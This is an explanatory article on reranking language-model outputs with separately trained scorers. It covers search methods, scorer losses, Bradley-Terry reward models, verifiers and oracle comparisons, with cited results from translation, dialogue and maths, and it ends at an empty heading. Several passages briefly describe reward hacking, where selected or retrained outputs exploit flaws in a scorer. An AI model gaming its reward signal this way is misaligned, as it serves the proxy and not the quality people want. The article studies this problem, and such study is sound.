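# Reranking generated outputs with a separately trained scorer: what it gains and when it overoptimises

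## What does it mean to rerank a model's outputs?

Reranking is a way to get better text from a language model without changing the model. The model produces several complete outputs for the same input, a second model gives each one a score meant to reflect its quality, and the system returns the output with the highest score. Researchers have used reranking for grammatical parsing, machine translation, computer code and mathematics, and it often gives a better result than the first model would have returned on its own. But the second model sometimes scores outputs wrongly, and the more outputs it scores, the more likely it is that the system returns one because of a scoring mistake.

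The *generator* is the model that writes the outputs. A *candidate* is one complete output that has not yet been chosen or rejected. A *scorer* is a separately trained model that gives each candidate a number, and a *reranker* is a scorer together with the rule that uses its numbers to choose among candidates.

### Probability, token by token

A generator works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the input and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. One special token marks the end of the text. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and because such products soon become tiny, people add up logarithms instead. For an input x and an output y of T tokens:

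log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

In an invented example, a generator has to translate one short sentence. Candidate A has three tokens, counting the end marker, with probabilities of about 0.50, 0.20 and 0.165. Their natural logarithms are about −0.7, −1.6 and −1.8, which add up to a log-probability of −4.1 for A, or a probability of about 1.7 per cent. Candidates B, C and D have log-probabilities of −4.6, −5.0 and −6.3.

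A language model has too many possible outputs to list and compare. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) notes that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more texts of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Practical systems therefore use shortcuts. *Sampling* draws each next token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different texts. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. *Greedy search* takes the most probable token at every step. It can miss a very probable word that only becomes available after a less probable one, as described in *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods. *Beam search* reduces this risk by keeping a fixed number of unfinished texts, say ten. It extends each of them by every possible token, keeps the ten most probable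 results, and repeats this until the most probable text it has kept is complete. It can still miss the most probable text overall. Sampling and beam search can both supply a reranker with its list of candidates.

### Why the most probable output need not be the best

A generator learns its probabilities by fitting a large body of text. No term in the training objective refers to the world or checks whether a statement is true, so high probability means "typical, not correct" (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*).

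A translation model's most probable output can be much worse than the one beam search finds. Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 English sentences into German using an exact search, which always finds the most probable translation. Each added token lowers a translation's log-probability, so their program could discard any unfinished translation that fell below the best finished one without risk of missing the most probable one. For 51.8 per cent of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, an automatic measure from 0 to 100 that compares a translation's word sequences with a human reference. Beam search with ten unfinished texts scored 30.3. It missed the most probable translation for 57.7 per cent of the sentences, which kept its output usable because that translation was so often empty.

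An empty text can have a higher log-probability than a good translation. For example, if the end marker has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the first step, the empty text has a log-probability of −9.2. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a lower log-probability of −10.2. Length is only part of the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne divided each log-probability by the length of the text, exact search recovered to 36.4 BLEU on the roughly half of the test set where this search was feasible. Ordinary beam search without the correction still scored higher on the same sentences, at 37.0.

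These were translation models from 2019, and the problem is not universal. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), which reviews the evidence, finds that low-quality outputs have high probability on some tasks but not others, and that the problem tends to be worse when the task constrains the output less. The most probable output is also only one text among a vast number, and the empty translation is rarely sampled even when it is the most probable. Eikema and Aziz (2020) conclude in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that a bad top output does not show that the model's distribution as a whole is bad. This is encouraging for reranking, which only needs good candidates to appear in the list.

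### Generate, score, choose

The procedure has three steps:

1. The generator produces n complete candidates for one input.
2. The scorer gives each candidate a number.
3. A rule turns the numbers into a choice, usually by taking the highest.

The number is the *proxy score*. It stands in for *true quality*, which is whatever the choice is supposed to improve. Since true quality is rarely open to direct measurement, experiments represent it by human ratings, by known correct answers, or by a further reward model that the experimenters treat as the truth and label "gold". In the invented example the four candidates look like this:

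| Candidate | Log-probability | Proxy score | True quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.1 | 0.62 | 70 |
| B | −4.6 | 0.81 | 88 |
| C | −5.0 | 0.90 | 55 |
| D | −6.3 | 0.74 | 92 |

Going by likelihood, the system returns A. With only A and B on the list, the reranker returns B, and true quality goes up from 70 to 88. With all four on the list it returns C, which has the highest proxy score and the lowest true quality. Doubling the number of candidates has made the result worse than no reranking at all. D, the best translation, comes last by likelihood and third by proxy score. (The numbers are chosen to make the failure visible; how often it happens is a matter for experiment.)

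*Best-of-n* sampling draws n candidates and returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Overoptimisation* occurs when selection on the proxy score goes so far that true quality levels off or falls. It is also called *reward hacking* when the winning output exploits a flaw in the scorer. Both n and the *KL divergence* measure how hard a system selects. The KL divergence shows how far the distribution of chosen outputs has moved from the generator's own. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the chosen outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, a rule that discarded half of the generator's probability and kept the rest in proportion would double the probability of every remaining output, giving a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

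*Guided decoding* uses a similar scorer while the text is being generated. As Wang and colleagues define it, an outside function, such as a classifier that detects toxic language, adjusts the probabilities of the next token. A reranker scores the text after it is finished, so it has more information. The generator set the probability of each early token before the later ones existed, whereas a scorer can evaluate the first word of a translation taking the last word into account.

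Reranking also differs from retraining, which changes the generator's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. After retraining, a single output may be enough. In the example, retraining against the scorer would raise the probability of C. Reranking leaves all four log-probabilities unchanged, but it requires producing and scoring n candidates for every input, and it can only return one of those candidates.

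### Kinds of scorer, and the oracle

Scorers differ in what they learn to predict. A *discriminator* learns to tell human-written text from generated text. A *reward model* learns from comparisons which of two outputs people prefer. A *verifier* judges whether an answer is correct. It may be a trained model or a test, such as running a program on cases with known results. In translation, a *quality estimation* (QE) model scores a translation against the source text, without a reference translation.

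Researchers estimate how much a better scorer could gain by comparing the current one with an *oracle ranker*, which chooses using information that is unavailable in real use, such as the reference answer or the true quality. In the example, the oracle returns D. *Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (Farinhas, Li and Martins, 2024) gives the failure rates of perfect and random rerankers for tasks where an output is either acceptable or not. Suppose each candidate is unacceptable with probability ε, independently of the others. A perfect reranker fails only if all N candidates are unacceptable, which has probability ε^N. A reranker that picks at random fails with probability ε, however many candidates there are. For ε = 0.3 and four candidates, the failure rates are 0.8 per cent and 30 per cent. In practice, a perfect reranker would usually fail more often than this, because candidates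 from one generator tend to share its errors.

An oracle score can overstate the quality of the candidates. *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Gildea and colleagues, 2004) used four human reference translations for each Chinese test sentence. When an oracle picked from 1,024 candidates using the same references that were later used to grade its choices, BLEU rose from 28.3 to 40.0, well above the 35.8 of human translators. When one reference was used for picking and the other three for grading, BLEU reached only 31.7. Some of the difference arises because a single reference is a poorer guide than several. But the 40.0 doesn't show that the list held translations better than a human's, because the oracle was selecting on a proxy for quality, the match to those particular references.

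### From parsers to reward models

Reranking is older than today's language models. Around 2000, statistical parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, built a tree through a sequence of small decisions and multiplied their probabilities, much as a generator multiplies those of its tokens. This made it awkward to use properties of the whole tree. *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing* (Collins and Koo, 2005) gives a simple example from part-of-speech labelling, a related task. Nearly every sentence contains a verb, but a model that labels words one after another needs twice as many internal states to track whether a verb has occurred. A reranker needs one extra feature, equal to 1 if the finished analysis has a verb and 0 if not.

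Their reranker, which Collins had first presented in 2000, combined the parser's own log-probability with about 500,000 such features. It raised the F-measure, which combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that are found, from 88.2 to 89.75 per cent. Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, started from a stronger parser and gave their reranker the 50 most probable parses of each sentence. The parser's first choice scored 89.7, the reranker's choice 91.0 and the oracle's 96.8. An oracle choosing between only the top two parses reached 91.4, which is higher than the reranker's score with all 50.

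Translation was harder. In *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004) reranked 1,000 candidates per sentence and raised BLEU from 31.6 to 32.9 at best, a level that an earlier method of tuning the same kind of features had also reached. They observed that a sentence has one correct parse in the training data but several good translations, so when two candidates are close to different references, it is hard to say which one a scorer should prefer. Och and colleagues also tried using a parser's probability for each English candidate as a feature to catch bad grammar, but it seemed to do harm. The parser gave higher probabilities to the ungrammatical machine output than to the human translations, partly because the machine used more common words.

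Neural networks then replaced both the generator and the scorer. A neural translation model takes into account the whole source sentence and everything it has written so far, which removes much of the original reason for a second model. Lee, Auli and Ranzato (2021), in *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation*, saw two reasons to keep one. A scorer can assess the complete translation, and it learns from the generator's real outputs. The latter may help against *exposure bias*, the mismatch between training, where the generator continues correct prefixes, and use, where it continues its own text. Their scorer replaced hand-made features with a large pretrained network that takes the source sentence and the candidate together as input and returns a single number.

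Reward models are built in much the same way. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. Reward models are best known for their use in retraining the generator, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), but the same reward model can also rank candidate outputs. When retraining, developers usually penalise KL divergence from the original generator, because otherwise the generator may drift towards outputs that exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

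## How is a scorer trained?

A scorer is usually a pretrained language model adapted to output a single number. Developers train it on labelled candidates, adjusting its parameters to reduce a *loss*, a formula that measures how badly the scorer's numbers fit the labels. Two scorers with the same network and training candidates can give numbers that mean different things if their labels differ. A label can record how closely a translation matches a reference, whether a person or a machine wrote the text, which of two answers someone preferred, or whether an answer is correct.

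### Matching a metric over a list

The translation scorer of Lee and colleagues learns to predict which candidates will have a high BLEU score. For each source sentence x in the training data, beam search supplies n candidates u₁ to u_n, usually 50. A human reference translation r is available, so each candidate has a known BLEU score μ(uᵢ, r). The scorer processes the source sentence with one candidate at a time and outputs a number oᵢ. A function called the softmax then turns the n numbers into probabilities:

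p_M(uᵢ | x) = exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

The same function turns the BLEU scores into a target:

p_T(uᵢ) = exp(μ(uᵢ, r)/T) / Σⱼ exp(μ(uⱼ, r)/T)

The temperature T controls how much of the target goes to the best candidates. Training minimises the KL divergence between the target and the scorer's distribution. Because the target is fixed, this is the same as minimising

L = −Σⱼ p_T(uⱼ) log p_M(uⱼ | x)

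Before applying the second formula, Lee and colleagues rescale the BLEU scores in each list so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. With three candidates at 20, 30 and 40 BLEU, the scores become 0, 0.5 and 1. At their setting of T = 0.5, the targets are 9, 24 and 67 per cent. Rescaling makes training steadier, and it improved their result on validation data by 0.4 BLEU. It also discards information, because three candidates at 60, 61 and 62 BLEU get the same targets, although all three are better and the choice between them hardly matters. The softmax discards more, since adding 5 to every oᵢ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scores rank the candidates for one sentence but don't show whether any of them is good.

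The scorer needs the reference only during training, and afterwards uses just the source sentence and the candidate. It also learns the metric's faults. A correct translation worded differently from the reference has a low BLEU score, so training lowers the score the scorer gives it. Lee and colleagues trained a second scorer on translation edit rate, which counts the edits needed to turn a candidate into the reference. Each scorer did better on the metric it was trained on than on the other.

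*Regression* predicts the metric itself. Vassertail and Levy (2022), in *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking*, write BLEU as a fraction p between 0 and 1 and have the scorer output its own fraction P. Apart from a constant, the loss is

−[p log P + (1 − p) log(1 − P)]

which is smallest when P equals p. An output of 0.473 is a prediction of 47.3 BLEU, whichever sentence it belongs to, so this scorer can in principle flag a list in which every candidate is poor.

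*Pairwise ranking* trains on two candidates at a time. Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-Based Reranking*, use a score called an energy, E, where lower is better. Writing y_h for the candidate with the higher BLEU score and y_l for the other, their loss is

max(0, α[BLEU(y_h) − BLEU(y_l)] + E(y_h) − E(y_l))

The loss is zero once the better candidate's energy is lower than the other's by at least α times their difference in BLEU. The required energy gap therefore grows with the difference in quality, and is small for candidates that are nearly equal.

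All these methods process each candidate separately. Jiang, Lin and Ren (2022), in *PairReranker*, argue that candidates from one generator are so alike that a network should process two of them together, along with the input. Their network judges which of the two is better instead of giving each candidate a fixed score. Comparing every pair among 30 candidates would take 435 comparisons, so they compare each candidate only with the best so far, which takes 29. On a news summarisation test, their method scored 47.29 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, against 47.16 for an earlier scorer that processed candidates one by one. Lee and colleagues similarly added a layer that compared all 50 translations, but it made no difference. These results give little reason to abandon separate scores.

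### Telling human text from generated text

A discriminator needs no metric and no ratings. Its training data are texts by people and texts by a generator, and the label is the origin of each text. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, combine a discriminator with the generator in one probability model:

P(x) = P_LM(x) exp(−E(x)) / Z

Here P_LM(x) is the generator's probability for the complete text x, and E(x) is an energy that a second network computes from the whole text. Dividing by Z, the sum of P_LM(x) exp(−E(x)) over all possible texts, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model is called *residual* because the generator stays fixed and the energy only has to correct its errors.

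To train the energy, Deng and colleagues define the discriminator's probability that a person wrote x as D(x) = 1/(1 + exp(E(x))). The loss is −log D(x) for a human text and −log(1 − D(x)) for a generated one. Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* that this is the loss of an ordinary real-or-fake classifier. Training such a classifier therefore also trains a correction to the generator's probabilities.

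The reason becomes clear from a single text x. It occurs among the human texts with probability P_data(x) and among the generated texts with probability P_LM(x). If the two groups are equally large, its share of the average loss is proportional to

−[P_data(x) log D(x) + P_LM(x) log(1 − D(x))]

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives P_data(x)/D(x) = P_LM(x)/(1 − D(x)), which rearranges to

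D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = P_data(x) / P_LM(x)

The left side is the odds that a person wrote the text, which equal exp(−E(x)) by the definition of D. Multiplying both sides by P_LM(x) gives P_LM(x) exp(−E(x)) = P_data(x), so the combined model matches the distribution of human text exactly and Z equals 1. This holds for a perfect discriminator, which would need unlimited data and a flexible enough network. The generator must also give some probability to every text people write.

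Suppose only three texts are possible:

| | Generator probability | Data probability | Best discriminator's D | Odds | Generator probability × odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Text 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Text 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The generator produces text 1 too often and text 3 too rarely, and the odds are the exact factors that put this right. To use them, Deng and colleagues apply a resampling algorithm:

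1. Draw n texts from the generator.
2. Compute the energy of each.
3. Return one of the n at random, choosing text i with probability exp(−E(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(−E(xⱼ)).

As n grows, the output distribution approaches the data distribution, but with few samples the correction is only partial. In the example, n = 2 returns text 3 about 30 per cent of the time, up from the generator's 20 per cent but well below the data's 50. Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each 40-token passage. They also limited the generator to its ten most probable tokens at each step, which improved the samples but gave up the guarantee of an exact match.

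Best-of-n instead always returns the sample with the highest odds, so it returns text 3 whenever text 3 is among the samples. This happens 36 per cent of the time for n = 2, 59 per cent for n = 4 and 89 per cent for n = 10. As n grows further, the output is almost always text 3, although people write something else half the time. The discriminator in this example is perfect, so the distortion comes entirely from the selection rule.

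A discriminator's score measures how much the generator underproduces a text compared with people, so a text with high odds isn't necessarily good, or even common. If people write a fourth text once in 100 times and the generator writes it once in 1,000, its odds are 10, the highest of the four. The same text can also score differently against a different generator.

Real discriminators have to learn these odds from limited examples. Bakhtin and colleagues tested how well theirs could tell human passages from generated ones, where guessing would be right half the time. Discriminators trained and tested on the same collection were right 91.7 per cent of the time for fiction, 88.4 per cent for news and 76.4 per cent for Wikipedia, the smallest collection. Scoring by the generator's own log-probability was right only 50.5 to 57.1 per cent of the time, so the discriminators had learned differences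 that likelihood did not capture. But these differences did not carry over well to other kinds of text, and the discriminator trained on fiction was right only 63.5 per cent of the time on news and 59.1 per cent on Wikipedia. Training on all three collections brought accuracy back to about the original level or higher.

Deng and colleagues describe a further weakness in the loss, which treats human and generated texts symmetrically. A discriminator can therefore succeed by learning either what human text is like or what the generator's typical faults are, and it tends to learn the faults because they are simpler. Its scores then mostly filter out the worst samples. If the generator is poor, the discriminator learns little because the classification task is too easy, and acceptable texts are too rare for resampling to find.

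A scorer that can tell a reference translation from a generated one may still be bad at comparing two generated ones, which is what reranking requires. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this on German–English translation by including the reference in some of the training pairs for their pairwise loss. The reranker reached 35.7 BLEU when no pair included a reference, but only 33.8, about the same as plain beam search, when every pair did. They think this is because the translation model hardly ever produces the reference, so learning to prefer it teaches the reranker little about the candidates it has to choose from.

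### Predicting preferences

Many requests to a chatbot have no reference answer, and a human-written reply isn't necessarily a helpful one. Developers therefore show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The standard way to turn such comparisons into scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952 and is also used to rank sports teams. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

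P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give each response a 50 per cent chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. To train a reward model, developers make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

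−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 point lower.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. When all comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, adding 10 to the score of every response to just one prompt would not change the reward model's loss. This doesn't affect best-of-n, because it compares responses to one prompt. But the training objective doesn't justify a fixed cut-off, such as rejecting every response that scores below 2.

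The Bradley-Terry model is used differently in reward-model training than in sport, because each response typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models by users' votes. The Arena had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, more than 26,000 for each, so it could estimate each model's score directly. In reward-model training, N responses give only N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores requires at least on the order of N log N. The reward model therefore has to predict each score from the response's text, and its predictions for new responses depend on how well the network has generalised.

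Sun and colleagues also describe the formula's assumptions about people. Each response has one fixed value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between these biases follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. The formula therefore treats disagreement as noise around a shared value, which fails when people want different things. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer a short answer by 1 point, while 40 per cent prefer a long one by 5 points. The long answer is better by 1.4 points on average, but if everyone votes for the answer they prefer, the short one wins 60 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher score. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof that, if preferences depend on something the scorer can't observe and the pairs are drawn uniformly, Bradley-Terry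 training ranks responses by their average chance of winning rather than their average value.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other limits. A single score ranks all responses in one order, so it can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also merges separate qualities, such as safety and helpfulness, into one number. Long responses tend to score higher because they are more likely to contain something the annotator wanted.

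The basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, notes that training with it often gives equally good videos quite different scores. The paper instead adds a tie as a third possible outcome, which keeps the scores of tied videos close together. Developers also usually reduce each judgement to "chosen" and "rejected", which makes strong preferences hard to tell from weak ones. According to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's Llama 2 used a modified loss that required a strongly preferred response to score further above the rejected one. Meta dropped this change for Llama 3 after seeing its benefits diminish at larger scale.

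Some of these problems matter less for reranking than for other uses, because choosing the best candidate depends only on the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that Bradley-Terry is a sound choice but not a necessary one, and propose training an ordinary yes-or-no classifier on the same comparisons.

### Predicting correctness

Where answers can be checked, the label can be the truth itself. To build a verifier for mathematics, developers have a generator write many solutions to problems with known answers. They label a solution r = 1 if its final answer is right and r = 0 if it is wrong. The verifier outputs a probability p that the solution is correct, with the loss

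−[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)]

This is the same formula as the discriminator's loss, with "correct" in place of "written by a person". Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, p can be interpreted without comparing it to other candidates' scores. If all the candidates for a problem have a p of about 0.05, the verifier is predicting that they are probably all wrong. A developer could also train a Bradley-Terry model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, but its scores would only be relative, and problems that the generator always or never solves would supply no pairs.

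*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced the GSM8K collection of school mathematics problems, trained its verifiers to make a prediction after every token and not only at the end. Every token in a solution has the same label, so the loss becomes an average over the T tokens:

−(1/T) Σₜ [r log pₜ + (1 − r) log(1 − pₜ)]

Early in a solution, the best possible pₜ is the share of solutions starting the same way that end in the right answer. At the last token, pₜ is the verifier's estimate for the whole solution.

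The label depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out has r = 1 at every token, including the mistaken ones, while a sound argument with a slip in the last line has r = 0 throughout. *Process reward models* address this by learning from a separate label for each reasoning step, typically correct, neutral or incorrect. People or an automated method must supply these labels, so the training data takes more work to produce.

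A process reward model also needs a rule for combining its step scores, and the rule can change which solution ranks first. Suppose one solution has steps scored 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50, and another has four steps scored 0.80. The first has the higher mean, 0.84 against 0.80, and the higher product, 0.43 against 0.41. But the second has the higher minimum, 0.80 against 0.50, so it ranks first under that rule. Using the minimum makes sense if a single false step invalidates an argument, and using the mean does if the step scores are noisy.

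### One label for a whole text

A generator learns from every token, so a 25-token training sentence gives it 25 predictions to correct. A scorer usually learns from one label, or one comparison, for the entire text. Lee and colleagues had 326,000 German–English sentence pairs for a scorer with about 270 million parameters, so one update's worth of information per pair was very little. A network of that size can *overfit*, which means it lowers its loss by memorising the training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones.

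Their experiments show how much the scorer depended on extra data and pretraining. The training data included *back-translated* examples, made by using a reverse model to translate ordinary English text into German. On validation data, beam search scored 24.7 BLEU and the full reranker 27.6. Without the back-translated data, the reranker scored only 25.6, losing about two thirds of the gain. Starting from random parameters instead of a pretrained network lowered the score by 0.8 BLEU. Shrinking the network also lowered the score, although a smaller network has less capacity to memorise. The reranker scored 26.7 with 3 layers and 27.1 with 6, compared with 27.6 for the full 12.

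Vassertail and Levy's scorer was a copy of the translation model, trained on the same sentences and with almost no added parameters. It needed dozens of generated translations per source sentence to do slightly better than length-corrected log-probability, and its gains levelled off at about 64 translations. They suggest that the larger gains in earlier work may come from additional data and pretraining rather than from the reranking objective. They did not test this directly, since their scorer predicted absolute BLEU and the earlier ones learned relative scores, but the back-translation result also suggests this.

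Bradley-Terry training is particularly prone to overfitting. The loss never reaches zero, and raising the chosen response's score further above the rejected one's always lowers it a little more. Repeated training on one comparison therefore keeps driving the two scores apart, even if the annotator was nearly indifferent. Lambert notes that developers commonly go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

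A reward model can overfit within a single pass over its training comparisons, because the same response can appear in several of them. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, annotators ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the repeated responses caused the reward model to overfit in one pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together, as one training example, which also saved computation because the network had to score each response only once.

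Predicting after every token gives a verifier more to learn from, although all the tokens in a solution share one label. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* found that verifiers trained this way overfitted less than those that made one prediction per solution. Both kinds benefited from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to keep it from relying too heavily on any one part.

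A generator produces better outputs for inputs whose reference answers it was trained on than for new inputs. A scorer trained on those better outputs therefore learns from candidates unlike those it will rank in use, and Jiang and colleagues found that it performs badly. To avoid this, they split the training data in half, trained one generator on each half, and had each generator write candidates only for the half it had not seen.

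## How much better is the reranker's choice than the generator's own?

Trained rerankers usually choose better outputs than the generator's own search does, but they achieve only part of the improvement possible with the available candidates. Lee and colleagues measured both in 2021. They used beam search to generate 50 translations of each source sentence, then compared several methods of choosing among them. *Noisy-channel reranking* uses a weighted sum of three log-probabilities: the generator's for the translation, a reverse model's for the source sentence given the translation, and a language model's for the translation on its own. None of these models is trained to rank candidates. The trained reranker combined its own score with the generator's log-probability, and a further system combined all the scores. The oracle chose the candidate with the highest BLEU score against the human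 reference.

| BLEU on test data | Beam search | Noisy channel | Trained reranker | Both combined | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 27.7 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 37.4 |
| English–German | 26.6 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 35.9 |
| Russian–English | 34.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 47.0 |
| English–Tamil | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

For German–English, the combined system gained 4.1 of the 9.7 points between beam search and the oracle, or 42 per cent. The share was 33 per cent for English–German, 24 per cent for Russian–English and 14 per cent for English–Tamil, where the generator was weak and no method helped much. The trained reranker's results ranged from 0.1 BLEU below noisy-channel reranking to 0.6 above it. It needed about half the computation, because it runs one extra model over the candidates instead of two.

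People noticed the improvement in a minority of sentences. Raters scored German–English translations of 750 sentences from 0 to 100, and Lee and colleagues counted average differences below 5 points as ties. The combined system beat beam search on 149 sentences, lost on 82 and tied on 519. Against noisy-channel reranking alone, it won on 123 sentences and lost on 108, a margin that chance would produce about a third of the time.

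The trained reranker did better with longer candidate lists. On validation data, its lead over beam search grew from 1.4 BLEU with 5 candidates to 3.4 with 200, while beam search stopped improving at about 10. Even a scorer trained on lists of 5 gained 3.2 BLEU when it ranked 200. There was no sign of overoptimisation in this range, but BLEU was also the measure the scorer had learned to predict.

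### Where the gain comes from

Reranking may help partly because the scorer can read the whole output in both directions. When Lee and colleagues replaced their scorer with a left-to-right one, validation BLEU fell by 0.8. But the replacement was initialised from the translation model instead of the large pretrained network. Removing pretraining alone lowered BLEU by just as much, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

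Deng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on news text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model treats as plausible at each step, so lower is better. The generator alone had a perplexity of 17.6. Adding a left-to-right scorer with 203 million parameters lowered it to 15.6, and a bidirectional scorer with only 125 million lowered it to 14.6. Both scorers had learned from the same news collection. Starting the bidirectional scorer from a network pretrained on outside text lowered perplexity by only another 0.2. Reading in both directions therefore seems to help, although the two scorers also differed in their pretraining task.

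Extra data mattered more in translation, where back-translated examples accounted for 2.0 BLEU of the gain from Lee and colleagues' reranker. The generator had not been trained on these examples, so part of the reranker's advantage may have come from training on more text. When Lee and colleagues trained the generator on them too, beam search rose from 24.7 to 31.6 BLEU, more than twice the gain from reranking the original generator's output. Reranking the stronger generator's output then added 1.5 BLEU, slightly less than the 1.7 from noisy-channel reranking.

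A scorer that read only the translation did only 0.2 BLEU worse than one that also read the source sentence. Accuracy could still have mattered, because the final choice also used the generator's log-probability, which depends on the source.

### Preferences for continuations and dialogue

Lower perplexity does not necessarily mean better text, so Deng and colleagues also asked people to compare continuations of 333 news passages. With a bidirectional scorer, their resampling algorithm's continuation beat the plain generator's on 56 to 59 per cent of passages, depending on the scorer's size. It won on 58 to 60 per cent against a generator with twice as many parameters. With the left-to-right scorer, it beat the plain generator's on 53 per cent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Human-written continuations still beat those of the strongest reranked system on 55 per cent of passages.

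In dialogue, reranking fell much further short of the oracle. In *Reranking Overgenerated Responses for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Hu, Vulić and colleagues (2022) sampled 20 replies at each turn of conversations about tasks such as finding a restaurant. On development data, an oracle that chose the reply closest to the real one scored 16.2 BLEU above greedy search. On test data, the best reranker in their main comparison raised BLEU by 2.0, to 20.0.

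The generated candidates were hard to tell apart. One scorer picked the real reply from among replies to other conversations 77 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent by chance. But when it ranked 20 generated replies to the same conversation, its choices scored 17.1 BLEU, worse than greedy search. Hu and colleagues got better results by training a scorer on generated replies, labelled by whether they were closer to the real reply than the greedy reply was.

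In Hu and colleagues' test of two kinds of reranker, human preferences did not match BLEU scores. Six raters preferred the first kind, whose best BLEU score was 20.0, to greedy search in 49.5 per cent of comparisons. They preferred the second kind, whose best score was 19.6, in 57.8 per cent. The raters often disagreed with each other, so both percentages are uncertain.

### What an oracle score shows

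An oracle score is an upper limit only for methods that choose from the same list and are graded by the same measure. Bhattacharyya and colleagues drew 100 random samples for each German sentence instead of using beam search, and their oracle reached 67.5 BLEU, against 33.9 for beam search. Their trained reranker reached 37.6, closing 11 per cent of that gap. Choosing the most probable sample gave only 34.0, because for most sentences likelihood was only weakly related to BLEU.

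That 11 per cent is not directly comparable with Lee and colleagues' 42 per cent, because the test sets differ and random samples vary more than beam-search candidates, which often differ in just a few words. More variety raises the oracle score even if the scorer cannot recognise the better candidates. When candidates vary too little, choosing between them makes little difference. On a second dialogue collection, Hu and colleagues' 20 samples contained only 10.4 different replies on average, and reranking gained 0.5 BLEU.

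The oracle also benefits from luck. Suppose 50 translations of a sentence are equally good, but their BLEU scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points because some happen to share more words with the reference. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest will be about 22 points above the average, and the oracle will show that gain without having picked a better translation. In the test by Och and colleagues, the oracle's advantage shrank sharply when it was graded on references it had not used, which suggests that luck explains some of the advantage in practice.

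The same bias affects oracles that choose between models. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) points out that the usual method estimates each model's success rate on a prompt from a few samples and takes the highest estimate, which overstates what is achievable. If two models each solve a problem half the time and a researcher runs each four times, the higher of the two observed rates will average 64 per cent.

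Grading against exact answers removes noise from the grading, but a generator can still be right by luck. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94 per cent of the time. An oracle would score 94 per cent on those guesses, while a chooser with no knowledge of the subject would score 25 per cent. Part of the oracle's gain may therefore be out of reach for any method that lacks the reference, so the share of that gain a reranker recovers is a harsh measure of the scorer.

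### When does the error vanish?

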